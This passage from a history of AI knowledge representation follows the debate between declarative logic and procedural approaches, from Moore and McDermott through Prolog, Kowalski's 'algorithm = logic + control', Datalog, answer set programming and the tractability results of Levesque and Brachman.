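Another argument for statements is that they can be true or false. Hayes made this argument in *In Defence of Logic* (1977), and Moore took it up in *The Role of Logic in Knowledge Representation and Commonsense Reasoning* (1982). To know something, Moore wrote, is to know that the world is one way and not otherwise. If a designer says a data structure represents the fact that John hit Mary, the structure is true if he did and false if he didn't, whether the designer calls it a formula, a frame or anything else. Logic is the branch of mathematics that studies this relation between expressions and the world.

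Semantic nets show what can happen without such a standard. A semantic net is a diagram of concepts joined by labelled links, and in the 1970s many people found it more approachable than logic. Winograd noticed that a link from "dog" to "person" could mean "every dog is owned by some person", "every person owns a dog" or "some people own dogs". If one programmer wrote a routine that assumed the first reading and another wrote one that assumed the third, both routines would run and nobody could say which was correct.

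The remedy is to interpret the basic symbols, as with stored sentences, and to add precise rules for the meaning of every larger expression. McDermott (1978) defended this method in *Tarskian Semantics, or No Notation Without Denotation!* It occasionally lets a designer prove things about the notation.

This argument about meaning is probably the strongest on the declarative side. A defender of procedures can reply that programs also have a standard of correctness, because a programmer can prove that a program meets its specification. But the specification is itself a set of statements about what the program should achieve, so anyone who makes this reply concedes the point.

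It doesn't follow that the machine has to store sentences, though. Newell distinguished what a system knows from how it stores that knowledge in a 1980 lecture, published in 1982 as *The Knowledge Level*. At the knowledge level, an observer describes a system by its goals and knowledge, and predicts that it will choose actions that its knowledge implies will lead to its goals. The symbol level, which is the level below, describes how the system stores the knowledge. Newell therefore saw logic, in a line that Moore quotes, as "a tool for the analysis of knowledge, not for reasoning by intelligent agents". Moore agreed that logic is a tool for analyzing knowledge, but thought that agents could also use it to reason.

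### What only logic expresses

Moore based his argument on a puzzle about three blocks in a row. A is green, C is blue, and the colour of B, in the middle, is unknown. The task is to determine whether a green block is next to one that isn't green.

The answer is yes. If B is green, it is next to C, which isn't. If B isn't green, then it is next to A, which is. A person sees this almost at once, but it takes three abilities that Moore thought no AI system of the time had unless its builders had based it on formal logic:

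- seeing that something has a property without knowing which thing has it
- recognising that either a statement or its negation must be true
- reasoning through the cases separately.

A procedure might handle the same puzzle by finding a green block, A, and checking whether its neighbour, B, is green. There is no record that it is. If the procedure treats whatever it can't find as false, it concludes that A is next to a non-green block and answers "yes", which is correct by luck. Asked instead whether two green blocks are next to each other, it answers "no", when the correct answer is "unknown". The same shortcut helped the walking procedure in the earlier blocks example, where the record was assumed to be complete, but it causes an error here.

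Moore argued that the essential features of logic all help to describe a situation that someone knows only partly. Disjunction ("or") lets us say that one of two things is true without knowing which. Negation lets us distinguish knowing that something is false from not knowing that it is true. A statement of existence lets us say that something exists without naming it. His practical example was a physician who can't decide between two diagnoses but doesn't need to, because the treatment is the same for both. Moore knew of no medical expert system that could reason this way in general. Some had special rules for particular cases, but the designers had done the reasoning for those cases themselves, and the systems would fail in any case the designers had missed.

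Admittedly, a programmer can write a routine that assumes B is green, works out the consequences, then assumes the opposite and tries again. But if the routine works for any statement about any subject, it is an inference engine. Moore accepted this and said that any formalism with these features is, to that extent, a logic. His claim is therefore partly true by definition. It is also a claim about meaning, with few implications for how the machine arranges its memory. For example, he cited a theorem prover by Sickel that stored formulas as a graph of possible matches and kept no explicit copy of their structure.

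The argument holds with that qualification. Its importance depends on how often a system has to act on partial information. Moore observed that if we knew the colour of the middle block, we could read the answer directly.

### What procedures offer

Some knowledge seems to be a way of doing something. Barr and Davidson give the example of riding a bicycle, and add that most mental activity, such as composing a sentence or proving a theorem, also involves this kind of knowledge. Goldstein and Papert, in *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge*, extended the idea to intelligence in general. They thought intelligence depended on using large amounts of varied knowledge "in procedural ways", and not on a few uniform principles. A linguist may stop after stating a rule of grammar, but an AI researcher also has to work out how a program can use the rule, along with all its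 other knowledge of language, in a reasonable time.

They contrasted two strategies, which Minsky and Papert had named in 1974. The power strategy looks for better general methods, such as improved resolution. The knowledge strategy looks for better ways to express, recognise and use particular knowledge. Their example was "John tickled the girl with the feather". When a program processes "tickled", it searches for a person tickling, a person being tickled and an instrument. It stores the fact that feathers are typical tickling instruments, so it can take the feather as the instrument. Given "John tickled the girl with the funny nose", it rejects the nose as an instrument and attaches it to the girl.

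The tickling example is a good argument for the knowledge strategy, but it's less clear that it favours procedures. "Feathers are typical tickling instruments" is a declarative statement. The procedural part is the arrangement that makes the program use this statement just when it has to decide where the phrase beginning "with" belongs. The example shows that a program needs particular facts at the right moment, which is a point about control.

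Skills are a better case for the procedural side. Ryle's argument about rules implied that a system needs procedures it can execute, and a description of cycling doesn't keep anyone upright. But a designer may still want the description. Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, remarked that Lisp procedures express preferences and plans very opaquely compared with the programmer's own explanation of what the program does. The argument from skills therefore supports including procedures in a system, but not relying on them alone.

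The claim that a reasoning system needs a place for advice about how to use its facts is entirely about control. Moore, though a defender of logic, thought this early criticism from MIT was largely justified. His example was the rule that a person is Jewish if that person's mother is Jewish. An engine that works backwards from the question "Is Ruth Jewish?" checks whether Ruth's mother is Jewish, then whether her mother's mother is, and so on without end. An engine that works forwards from the fact that Ruth's maternal grandmother is Jewish derives that Ruth's mother is, then that Ruth is, and stops. Other rules work better backwards, so no single direction suits every rule.

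A reasoning system therefore needs somewhere to store advice such as "use this rule forwards". PLANNER stored it in the rule, with a separate type of theorem for each direction. Moore suggested that a logical language could do much the same with two kinds of arrow. Hayes had proposed in 1973 that the engine should reason about such choices using further statements, and McDermott and others built experimental systems along these lines. The argument that systems need advice holds up, but it gives no reason to turn the facts themselves into procedures. Kowalski later expressed the separation of facts from advice about their use as "algorithm = logic + control".

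Defenders of logic had to give some ground here too. Moore wrote three definitions of "above" for a stack of blocks. In all of them, x is above y if x is directly on y. They differ in what they add:

- x is on some z, and z is above y
- x is above some z, and z is on y
- x is above some z, and z is above y.

The three definitions are equivalent for any finite number of blocks, but they behave differently in a standard prover. One of the first two suits a search for everything above a given block, and the other suits a search for everything below it. The third is hard to control for any purpose. Early researchers often chose axioms because they were short and simple, without considering how a prover would use them. Someone who writes statements for a machine has to think at least some of the time about how it will run them, which weakens McCarthy's hope that people could instruct a machine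 without knowing how it works.

The remaining argument is that direct calls avoid search. Bobrow describes a specialist procedure for "left of" that has a list of objects with their coordinates and compares two numbers to find out whether X is left of Y. With 1,000 objects, the list has 1,000 entries, whereas storing the answer for every pair would take 499,500 facts. An engine that stored only some of those facts would have to search for a chain connecting X to Y.

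Defenders of logic have not answered this argument for tasks where the builder knows the questions in advance. But the argument has a limit, which connects it with Moore's puzzle. If we know only that X is left of some object that is left of Y, and have no coordinates, the specialist can't help, although a two-step proof gives the answer immediately. The specialist's speed depends on having complete information in the expected form.

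### Frames as a compromise

By 1974 several researchers wanted facts and procedures in the same structure. Minsky (1974), in *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*, complained that most theories in AI and psychology were built from pieces too small and unstructured to explain how quickly people think. He proposed the frame, a data structure for a typical situation such as a child's birthday party. The top of a frame contains what is always true of the situation. The lower levels have slots for the details, each with conditions on what may fill it and usually a default value that the machine uses until it has other information. A frame also includes information about how to use it, what to expect next, and what to do if that expectation fails.

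Winograd was developing a similar notation with Bobrow. His frames for "give" and "pay" show how the combination was supposed to work. Giving is a kind of act, with slots for the giver, the recipient and the object. Paying is a kind of giving in which the object is money and the reason is a debt. If every act has a time and a place, the system can infer that every payment has them too, without anyone storing this separately.

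Suppose the system has to decide whether some event was a payment. A general procedure can check whether the event fills the slots of the "pay" frame. If this is too slow, a programmer can attach a special procedure to the frame, which the system will use first. Winograd wanted simple facts to stay declarative, with procedures added where they helped, so that nobody had to decide beforehand exactly how the system would use each piece of information.

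Besides questioning logic's efficiency, Minsky argued that it was poorly suited to representing approximate solutions, and that thinking always begins with imperfect plans and images and gradually improves them. For example, a program that recognises a clock may assume by default that it has hands, then have to withdraw the assumption when it finds none. Classical logic makes no provision for this because it is monotonic, meaning that adding a statement never removes a conclusion. The objection is about meaning, because it concerns which conclusions a set of statements supports, so better control doesn't answer it. Logicians had to develop non-monotonic systems, in which further information can cancel a conclusion.

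Frames were meant as a compromise, but they settled less of the dispute than hoped. Minsky admitted that he often proposed representations without specifying the processes that would use them, and Winograd said he had no working system yet. Frames also share the problems of both declarative and procedural representations. "Hands: two" could be a claim about this clock, typical clocks or every clock, so frames need rules for what their entries mean, just as semantic nets do. An attached procedure may be as hard to read as any other, and if it disagrees with the general method, the frame contains two inconsistent versions of the same knowledge. Bobrow added that a program that forces its input into an expected framework can easily miss whatever doesn't fit. Still, frames show that a designer can choose between statements and procedures separately for each piece of knowledge.

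### The quarrel over procedural semantics

A more ambitious version of the procedural view held that procedures could explain meaning itself. SHRDLU had turned the phrase "a red cube which supports a pyramid" into a short program for finding one. In *Procedural Semantics* (1977), the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird developed the broader idea that understanding a sentence resembles compiling it into a program that the mind can run. The philosopher Jerry Fodor attacked this idea in *Tom Swift and His Procedural Grandmother* (1978). *Some References on the Procedural-Declarative Controversy* (Rapaport, 2001) lists two further papers in the exchange, the last from 1979.

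Fodor's main objection was that compiling a sentence only translates it into other symbols. An instruction to check whether entry 17 in the machine's memory contains the word "red" is about that entry, and something else has to make the entry stand for a cube. Johnson-Laird could reply that a theory of how people process sentences doesn't have to explain how words come to refer to things. But then it isn't a full theory of meaning, so procedures have no special claim to provide one. Stored sentences have the same problem, because they need an interpretation too.

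### McDermott changes his mind

McDermott helped criticise PLANNER in the early 1970s and then became a defender of logic. He gave up most of that position in *A Critique of Pure Reason* (1987). Reichgelt (1987), summarising the paper, listed McDermott himself among the "logicists" it attacked, along with McCarthy, Hayes and Moore.

Logicists argued that intelligent programs need a great deal of knowledge, and that people can and should write it down before they write the programs. This requires a notation whose meaning doesn't depend on any program, and logic provides one. Deduction then determines what follows from the knowledge. McDermott's main objection was that much reasoning isn't deductive. Someone who sees an empty soda cup may infer that a person drank the soda, but it could have been spilled. If most inferences are like that, the written knowledge alone doesn't determine what a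 program should conclude, and the builder has to describe the program as well.

McDermott rejected several defences of logic. One was to add a metatheory, a set of statements about how to use the other statements. He replied that if metatheories can do anything at all, "we might as well admit that we are programming after all". Another was non-monotonic logic, which he challenged with a well-known example. Fred is alive and a gun is loaded. Someone waits for a while and then shoots Fred. Under the system's rules, shooting someone with a loaded gun kills them, and things stay as they are unless there is a reason for them to change. The system should conclude that Fred dies, but the formal systems of the time equally allowed a story in which the gun became unloaded during the wait and Fred survived. Each story contains one unexpected change, and the logic gave no basis for preferring the sensible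 one.

McCarthy answered in *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986), written before McDermott's paper appeared in print. He agreed that explaining the empty cup takes more than deduction, but insisted that deduction was still essential. His group had already found two ways of dealing with Fred, by giving priority to earlier events, and he expected to solve any further problems McDermott raised. He also predicted that anyone who devised a rival notation for general common sense would end up "reintroducing most of logic".

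In another file from the same month, *Difficulties with logic approach to AI* (1986), he called some of McDermott's difficulties real and others imaginary, and added more, including the frame problem, which is unrelated to Minsky's frames. Bobrow had illustrated it with a cup of coffee pushed off a table. The cup has moved, the table hasn't, and the coffee is no longer in the cup, so the system has to work out which of its old facts still hold. Procedural systems have the same difficulty, because a programmer who writes a procedure for pushing things has to remember every record it should change.

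Bobrow and Stefik thought McDermott had not gone far enough. They wrote that logic provides "exactly one kind of leverage", making the soundness of an argument explicit. It doesn't generate possible solutions or determine which is better. They wanted to use logic to show the assumptions and steps behind a conclusion, and other methods to find the conclusion. They also rejected writing down the knowledge before building a program. In their experience, much of what experts know is missing from textbooks, and the way to discover it is to build a program, let an expert watch it make mistakes, and add what it lacks.

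Doyle agreed with much of McDermott's criticism but still wanted builders to specify a system's knowledge before implementing it. He regarded reasoning as an activity, so he judged an inference by whether it was worth making. Most valid deductions are a waste of time, and two agents with the same beliefs may behave intelligently or stupidly depending on what they want. The builder should therefore specify preferences and plans as well as facts. Doyle disagrees with Bobrow and Stefik less than this suggests, because a builder can write a specification, test it in a program and then revise it. They differ mainly over how much anyone can get right before testing.

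Hewitt instead objected that McDermott had overlooked inconsistency. Engineers assessing a nuclear power station may have one small theory that implies the plant is safe on a given day and another that implies it isn't. Deduction works well within each theory but offers no way to choose between them, so people have to debate and negotiate. This is a serious objection to putting all of a machine's knowledge into one set of axioms, but a weaker one to expressing knowledge as statements, because the engineers could hardly locate their disagreement if neither theory's implications were stated.

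McDermott's critique is strongest against the view that deduction fully explains reasoning. It does little to weaken the earlier arguments about truth and partial information, since a program that makes uncertain guesses still benefits from a clear account of what its guesses mean. Moore later distinguished three roles for logic in a similar way in *The Role Of Logic In Artificial Intelligence*: a tool for analysis, a means of representing knowledge and reasoning with it, and a programming language. McDermott's objections apply mainly to the second role. Using logic as a programming language raises a separate problem, because each sentence must both state something true and run efficiently.

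## Can one statement be both a fact and a program?

Kowalski's answer was yes, at least for one kind of statement. A Horn clause, named after the logician Alfred Horn, is a rule of the form "A if B₁ and B₂ and so on", with a single conclusion. If it has no conditions, it simply states a fact. Kowalski pointed out in 1974 that "A if B and C" has two readings:

- A is true if B and C are true.
- To show A, show B and then C.

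A clause such as "A if B and C" can be read as a fact or as a program. As a fact, it claims that A is true if B and C are, and a person can check that claim without a computer. As a program, it is a procedure for showing A, and the conditions B and C are calls to other procedures. Logic programming means running such statements as programs.

PLANNER's rules could also mean "to show A, show B". But Kowalski (2014), in *History of Logic Programming*, objects that PLANNER mixed logic and control so thoroughly that the logical part was difficult to pick out. A Horn clause can be read both as a logical statement and as a procedure.

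Joining two lists is the standard example. It takes two clauses:

- Joining the empty list to Y gives Y.
- Joining "H followed by X" to Y gives "H followed by Z", if joining X to Y gives Z.

Both clauses are true of all lists. To join [1, 2] to [3, 4], the machine uses the second clause to set aside the 1, then uses it again to set aside the 2. The first clause then gives [3, 4], and putting the two items back gives [1, 2, 3, 4]. A user can also ask which pairs of lists join to make [1, 2]. The same clauses give three answers: the empty list and [1, 2], [1] and [2], or [1, 2] and the empty list. In most languages, a programmer would have to write a separate routine for splitting lists. In *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond*, Körner, Leuschel and colleagues (2022) use this definition as a rule-of-thumb test of whether a system counts as Prolog, the best-known logic programming language.

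### From French sentences to Prolog

The second reading is useful only if the prover behaves like a computer calling procedures. SL-resolution, which stopped provers from trying a rule's conditions in every possible order, came close to this. In *The birth of Prolog*, Colmerauer and Roussel (1992) recall noticing that SL-resolution kept its unfinished goals in a stack, much as ordinary programming languages do with procedure calls.

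With Horn clauses, the method becomes simpler still. The prover keeps a list of goals. At each step it picks a goal, finds a clause whose conclusion matches it, and replaces the goal with that clause's conditions. When the list is empty, the prover has proved the original goal. The full SL method sometimes had to compare a goal with earlier goals in the same proof, but Horn clauses never require this. Researchers later named the simplified method SLD-resolution.

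Colmerauer's group in Marseille wanted a computer to draw conclusions from French text; they hadn't set out to invent a programming language. In 1971 their system could learn from a few sentences that Tom was a cat and that cats kill mice, and conclude that Tom killed mice. When a user asked what Tom ate, it replied, "What cats who do not like mice who eat cheese eat." It reasoned with a theorem prover, but its grammar needed a separate language, Q-systems.

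Kowalski visited the Marseille group for a few days in the summer of 1971 and again in the spring of 1972. By the end of the second visit, they knew how to write axioms for tasks such as adding numbers and joining lists so that an SL prover computed the results efficiently. Colmerauer then found a way to write the grammar as clauses too, so the whole system could be written in logic. Roussel implemented the first Prolog (short for "programmation en logique") that autumn.

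The first large Prolog program had 610 clauses. In one test, a user entered three statements: every psychiatrist is a person, every person a psychiatrist analyses is sick, and Jacques is a psychiatrist in Marseille. The program concluded that Jacques was a person, but its answer to whether he was sick was "I don't know."

To get this working, the group made what Colmerauer and Roussel call a "draconian decision" to simplify SL-resolution, even though the result could miss some proofs. They didn't yet know that the simplified method misses no proofs when every clause is a Horn clause. Like PLANNER's designer, they chose backtracking to save memory. Backtracking can miss an answer even with Horn clauses, because the machine may follow an endless line of search and never reach the one that succeeds. They left it to programmers to make sure their programs stopped.

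Kowalski, who had trained as a logician and confessed to "a faint revulsion for programming", at first found this incomplete search hard to accept. He did not appreciate Prolog's balance between a theorem prover and a programming language until around 1976. In *The Importance of Logic Programming* (1984), McCarthy credited the invention to Colmerauer and Kowalski, working partly together and partly independently.

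### Two definitions of "above"

Prolog's control strategy is fixed. It tries clauses in the order they appear in the program, works through each clause's conditions from left to right, and follows each choice as far as it can before going back to try another. The order in which clauses and conditions are written therefore affects how the program runs.

The three blocks from earlier show how much this matters. Two programs both contain the facts that A is on B and B is on C, and the rule that X is above Y if X is on Y. (Recording that C is on the table would add a few steps to each run without changing the outcome.) The first program also has this rule:

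X is above Y if X is above Z and Z is above Y.

A user asks whether C, the bottom block, is above A, the top one. Prolog proceeds as follows:

1. It checks whether C is on A. There is no such fact, so the short rule fails.
2. It turns to the longer rule, and looks for some Z that C is above.
3. It tries the short rule for this new goal, and looks for something that C is on. There is nothing.
4. It tries the longer rule for the same goal. To find something that C is above, it must first find something that C is above.

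Prolog is now back where it was at step 2. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until it runs out of memory, and never reaches the condition "Z is above Y".

The second program has a slightly different rule:

X is above Y if X is on Z and Z is above Y.

This time the run is short:

1. Prolog checks whether C is on A, and finds no such fact.
2. It turns to the longer rule, and looks for some Z that C is on. There is nothing.
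3. It has no more rules to try, so it answers "no".

Both programs imply the same facts about which block is above which. Maarten van Emden and Kowalski defined the meaning of a Horn clause program as the smallest set of facts that makes all its clauses true. For both programs, that set contains the two facts about "on", plus "A is above B", "B is above C" and "A is above C".

A programmer who tested the first program only on questions whose answer is "yes" would miss its fault. If a user asks whether A is above C, the program finds that A is on B and that B is on C, and correctly answers "yes". It is right about every such pair of blocks in this stack, and gets stuck only when the answer is "no" or when the user asks for more answers.

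The second program is also fragile. Swapping the rule's conditions gives "X is above Y if Z is above Y and X is on Z". The order of conditions joined by "and" makes no difference in logic, but Prolog now starts by looking for something above A, which requires first looking for something above A, so it loops again.

### "Algorithm = logic + control"

Kowalski summed up the lesson in 1979 as "algorithm = logic + control". The logic is what the statements mean, the control is how the engine uses them, and together they determine what the machine does. A programmer can therefore fix the loop either by rewriting the rule, as in the second program, or by keeping the original rule and changing how the engine searches.

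Before Kowalski's second visit to Marseille, Hayes had been arguing in Edinburgh that computation is controlled deduction, so that running a program and proving a theorem are the same kind of activity. In a 1973 paper he proposed two separate languages, one for describing the problem without worrying about speed and the other for telling the engine how to solve it. If a program was slow, the programmer would change only the control, meaning the instructions to the engine.

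Kowalski thought this was more like running a specification than writing a program. He wanted programmers to be free to change either the logic or the control, but Prolog's control is fixed, so they mostly have to change the logic. Hayes and Kowalski also disagreed about who had the idea first. Hewitt reports that Hayes complained to the head of their unit after Kowalski wrote from Marseille about programming in logic, and published the 1973 paper partly to record his own claim. Kowalski later admitted that he had largely failed to appreciate Hayes's ideas, partly because he had never programmed in Lisp.

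A rule for finding routes through a network can be true and still fail as a program. One natural rule is that there is a path from X to Y if there is a link from X to some Z and a path from Z to Y. If the links form a circle, Prolog may follow them forever. The usual solution is to add to "path" a list of the places already visited, and to require that Z isn't on it. Kowalski notes that some advocates of declarative programming consider this cheating. The new rule is still true, but it describes paths that avoid a given list of places, which someone who only wanted to describe the network would have no reason to mention.

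PRESS, an equation-solving program that Alan Bundy and Bob Welham described in 1981, came closer to what Hayes wanted. It had one set of statements for the rules of algebra and another for the rules for choosing among them. Both were in Prolog, so a person could read even the control rules as a set of claims. Kowalski thinks most applications don't need anything so elaborate.

Hayes's approach is better for someone who has to check whether the statements are true, because they aren't written to suit an engine. But someone still has to write the control, and the engine has to be flexible enough to follow it. Kowalski's approach works with a simple engine, but anyone who edits a program has to know how Prolog will run it.

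### Where the declarative reading breaks down

A rule written with Prolog's search in mind can still be true, but some of Prolog's other features allow rules that are false as statements and work only as instructions.

The clearest case is the cut, a mark that a programmer puts among the conditions of a rule. When Prolog reaches it, it commits to that rule and to the choices it has made so far in it, and won't come back to try alternatives. The first Prolog had several marks for pruning the search, and Colmerauer reduced them to this one in 1973. A programmer might use it to describe blocks:

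- The state of X is "covered" if some Y is on X, cut.
- The state of X is "clear".

If a user asks for the state of B, Prolog finds that A is on B and answers "covered", and the cut stops it from trying the second rule. For A it finds nothing on top, so it uses the second rule and answers "clear". Both answers are right. But the second rule, read as a statement, means that every block is clear, which is false. If the user asks whether the state of B is "clear", the first rule doesn't match the question, because its conclusion is "covered". Prolog then uses the second rule and answers "yes", even though A is on B.

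The 1973 version also let programs add and delete clauses while running. Colmerauer and Roussel say that users had sometimes needed to represent time or temporary information, and that nobody yet had a good theory of how to update a set of clauses. They therefore made an "extremely pragmatic decision" to allow side effects. As a result, a conclusion may depend on a clause that no longer exists, and reordering two conditions can change the answer. A contributor to the *LPW 1983 proceedings* (1983) described the "dirty" style this encouraged. Programmers short of memory would store useful results as new clauses, then make the program fail on purpose, whether or not anything was false, so that backtracking freed some space. They would then start again from the stored results.

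Prolog could even prove falsehoods. Suppose a program states that every number is less than the number after it, and a user asks whether any number is less than itself. The question matches the fact only if some number is its own successor. Robinson's resolution includes a check that rejects such circular matches, but the Marseille group dropped it in 1973 because it took too long. Without the check, the match succeeds and Prolog answers "yes".

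Negation as failure is easier to defend. Prolog treats "not B" as true if every attempt to prove B fails, so it can conclude that C is not above A. Keith Clark showed in 1978 that ordinary logic can justify this if the rules are read as complete definitions, so that "X is above Y if..." becomes "X is above Y if and only if...", and if different names are taken to stand for different things. With those additions, "C is not above A" follows logically. They also make explicit the assumption of completeness that the walking procedure left unstated, so a person can read and question it.

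Kowalski also used negation as failure to give a short solution to the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which facts survive an action. His two rules are that a fact holds after an action if the action brings it about, and that it holds if it held before and the action doesn't end it. Nobody has to list everything that a push leaves unchanged, because the program treats a fact as continuing unless it can show that the action ends it.

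But the record has to be complete. Ray Reiter showed that an "or" in the record can lead to a contradiction. If the record contains only "A or B is on C", the system can't prove that A is on C or prove that B is. It therefore concludes that neither is, which contradicts the record. This can't happen with Horn clauses, because a clause with a single conclusion can't express "A or B is on C". But Moore thought logic was valuable precisely because it could express this kind of partial information.

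### How to restore it, and at what price

Datalog, a language that database researchers developed in the 1980s, removes most of the difference that order makes. It has the same kind of rules as Prolog but no way to build lists or other nested structures, so only a limited number of facts can ever follow from a program. The engine can therefore start from the facts and keep applying the rules until nothing new appears. With the rule that made Prolog loop, it works like this:

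1. It starts with "A is on B" and "B is on C".
2. It adds "A is above B" and "B is above C".
3. It adds "A is above C".
4. It finds nothing more to add, and stops.

"C is above A" isn't among the results, so the answer is "no". Reordering the rules or their conditions wouldn't change the results. Datalog also allows "not" when the rules can be arranged in layers. For example, an engine can find every pair of connected places in a network before it identifies the unconnected pairs.

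In exchange, Datalog gives up being a general programming language and can't even define how to join two lists. An engine that works forwards also derives facts without using the question, so it would derive every fact about "above", however tall the stack, to answer a question about two blocks. Most Datalog systems reduce this waste by automatically rewriting the rules to take the question into account.

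Tabling keeps Prolog's backward search and its lists. The engine stores each goal in a table along with any answers it finds. When the looping program calls the goal of finding what C is above a second time, that goal is already in the table and still in progress, so the engine waits for answers from elsewhere instead of restarting the search. None arrive, so the search ends with nothing found below C, and the engine answers "no".

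The table takes up memory. As Körner and colleagues point out, programmers also have to say which rules should use it, so they still have to get some of the control right. Tabling also can't prevent every endless search, because a program that builds longer and longer lists may never repeat a query.

Answer set programming, which took shape in the late 1990s, moves further from Prolog. Its rules describe what a solution must be like, and a solver looks for sets of facts, called answer sets, that fit them. The rules "every country is red, yellow or green" and "no two neighbouring countries have the same colour" are almost a complete program for colouring a map. Each answer set is one way of colouring it.

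The definition of an answer set is what gives "not" a meaning that doesn't depend on any search. Suppose Pip is a bird, and a bird can fly unless the program shows that it can't. To test a candidate set of facts:

1. Use the candidate to decide whether each "not" condition holds.
2. Throw out every rule with a "not" condition that fails, and delete the "not" conditions from the other rules.
3. Work out what follows from the rules that remain. The candidate is an answer set if this gives back exactly the same facts.

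The set "Pip is a bird, Pip can fly" is an answer set. It doesn't contain "Pip can't fly", so the test removes the exception from the rule, and the remaining program yields the same two facts. If the programmer then adds that Pip is a penguin and that penguins can't fly, the only answer set contains "Pip can't fly". The same approach handles Bobrow's ostrich without the contradiction that arose in classical logic.

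This kind of program can also solve Moore's puzzle about the middle block of unknown colour. The rule that B is green or not green gives two answer sets, one for each case. Both contain the conclusion that a green block is next to one that isn't green, so the conclusion must be true.

Answer set programs usually have to give up nested structures too, so that the solver has a finite number of facts to process. A larger drawback is that programmers can no longer read a rule as a procedure, which was Kowalski's second reading. Datalog and answer set programming give up that reading to make statements safe to read as facts, so the programmer has to rely on the solver to search efficiently.

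The philosopher Paul Thagard claimed that logic can't easily express a useful procedure, such as catching a bus to get home if you have the fare. Kowalski replied that the procedure rests on the fact that you will get home if you have the fare and catch a bus. Reasoning backwards from the goal of being home turns this fact into the procedure, and the fact also explains why the procedure works.

### What deduction can't settle in advance

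Hewitt's objection, that nobody can deduce which of several simultaneous messages will arrive first, applies to all these languages. He accepts that a logic program can represent all the possible outcomes, but says it can't produce the one that happens. For example, if two people try to book the last seat on a flight at the same moment, the program can represent either of them getting the seat but can't determine which one does.

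A proof supports Kowalski's reply that he meant the standard notion of computability. In 1975 the logicians Andréka and Németi showed that Horn clauses can express anything computable by a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Logic programmers were shocked to learn later that Raymond Smullyan had published an equivalent result in 1956.

Hewitt's point is correct, but it is only weak support for preferring procedures to statements. He says himself that Turing machines can't settle the order of arrival either, so a numbered list of instructions has the same limitation. Something outside the program has to determine which request came first. Once the system records that order as a fact, ordinary rules can set who gets the seat, and the person who missed out can check the reasoning.

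### The Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, a ten-year programme involving all the country's major computer manufacturers, to build computers for AI with many processors working in parallel. The project used logic programming for its software from the start. A logical statement doesn't specify the order of the steps, so logic programming seemed a natural way to divide work among the processors.

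The project didn't achieve its objectives. Kowalski writes that parallel hardware, logic programming and AI applications all declined worldwide. Hewitt partly blames logic programming. He says that programs written as clauses were long-winded, ran much more slowly than direct message passing, and gave programmers no principles for organising large systems. He adds that single processors were getting faster so quickly that parallel machines struggled to compete, and that the manufacturers refused to turn the project's hardware into products. Kowalski thinks the project was ahead of its time, and cites tabling, Datalog and answer set programming as evidence.

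The project changed the hardware, the programming language and the applications at once, so we can't tell which of them made it fail. It is also a poor test of purely declarative programming, because the designers had put control back into its main language, KL1, to make it practical on parallel machines. KL1 belonged to a family of languages in which the engine commits to one rule and discards the alternatives, as if every rule contained a cut.

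Hewitt's complaint about organisation is the most relevant to maintenance, because logic provides no guidance on how to divide up a program of several thousand clauses.

The project did make Prolog internationally known, according to Prolog Heritage, a website about the Marseille group's work. Prolog also outlasted the project. Körner and colleagues found in 2022 that many versions were still in active development and that new ones kept appearing, although they differ enough that moving a program between them can be difficult.

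## When is it worth turning statements into procedures?

Horn clauses run well partly because they can't express "A or B is on C". In *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, Levesque and Brachman (1985) argued more generally that the more a language can express, the harder it can be to reason in it correctly. A builder who finds the reasoning too slow can restrict the language, or have the machine do some of the reasoning beforehand and store the results in a form that is faster to use. Whether either is worth it depends on what people will ask and how often the statements change.

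### What a language lets people leave unsaid

First-order logic is the standard logic of "and", "or", "not", "all" and "some". No program can always decide whether a first-order sentence follows from a given set of others. Without "all" and "some", a program can always decide, but computer scientists strongly believe that even the best program will take impractically long on some questions.

Levesque and Brachman illustrated the tradeoff with a table of university courses that lists two in computer science, csc248 and csc373. If the list is complete and different names stand for different courses, a database can count the rows to find that the department offers two courses. Now suppose we also know that csc148 or csc149 or both are computer science courses, and that csc373 is the only computer science course with an odd number. That rules out csc149, so csc148 must be a course and the total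 is three. Counting rows can't produce this answer, because a row can't record that at least one of two courses exists without specifying which.

Logic's advantage, according to Levesque and Brachman, is "what can be left unsaid". Moore had valued logic for the same reason, but Levesque and Brachman showed that a reasoner may then have to cover every case the statements leave open. For example, thirty independent either-or facts leave 2³⁰ combinations, or about a billion (Brachman and Levesque, lecture slides, 2005).

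Worst-case running time matters more for some uses than for others. A mathematician with an open problem may be content to let a prover run for months, but a robot that needs to know whether it is raining before it acts can't wait that long. Average running time is also hard to define for such a robot, because nobody can say what an "average" question would look like.

One remedy is to stop the prover after a fixed time and have it answer "unknown", which Levesque and Brachman called a pseudo-solution. The robot gets its answer on time, but that answer depends on how far the particular prover got as well as on what the stored statements mean. They considered restricting the language a pseudo-solution too, but it at least lets people work out exactly what the machine should conclude.

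### One small addition to a frame language

It is hard to tell by looking at a language whether it is restricted enough. Brachman and Levesque (1984), in *The Tractability of Subsumption in Frame-Based Description Languages*, studied a simple language for frames with four ways of building a description:

- AND combines descriptions, as in "a person who is also male".
- SOME requires a slot to have at least one filler, as in "someone with a child".
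- ALL restricts what can fill a slot, as in "someone whose children are all doctors".
- RESTR narrows the slot itself, for example from "child" to "male child", or son.

The machine has to decide whether everything that fits one description must also fit another. For instance, anyone whose children are all rich doctors also fits the description "someone whose children are all doctors." Systems use this test to classify new definitions, placing each below the more general definitions and above the more specific ones. Doyle and Patil describe this classification as essentially equivalent to logical entailment, so it can support most kinds of logical inference.

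Without RESTR, the test is easy. The program collects each description's requirements for each slot, then checks that every part of the general description has a match in the specific one. The time grows at most with the square of the length, so descriptions ten times as long take at most about a hundred times as long to compare. With RESTR, the problem is co-NP-complete, which means it is as hard as checking whether a formula of "and", "or" and "not" is true in every case. Almost all computer scientists believe no program can do this in reasonable time for every input.

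This is surprising because the language contains neither "or" nor "not". A small example shows how RESTR introduces reasoning by cases. Suppose that all of Anna's friends who have a pet are happy, and that all of her friends whose pets are all cats are happy. Then all her friends are happy. A friend with a pet is happy by the first statement. A friend with no pets has no pet that isn't a cat, and so is happy by the second. Comparing the descriptions part by part would miss this, because neither statement covers all of Anna's friends. Brachman and Levesque proved that a few more statements of this sort can encode any puzzle built from "and", "or" and "not".

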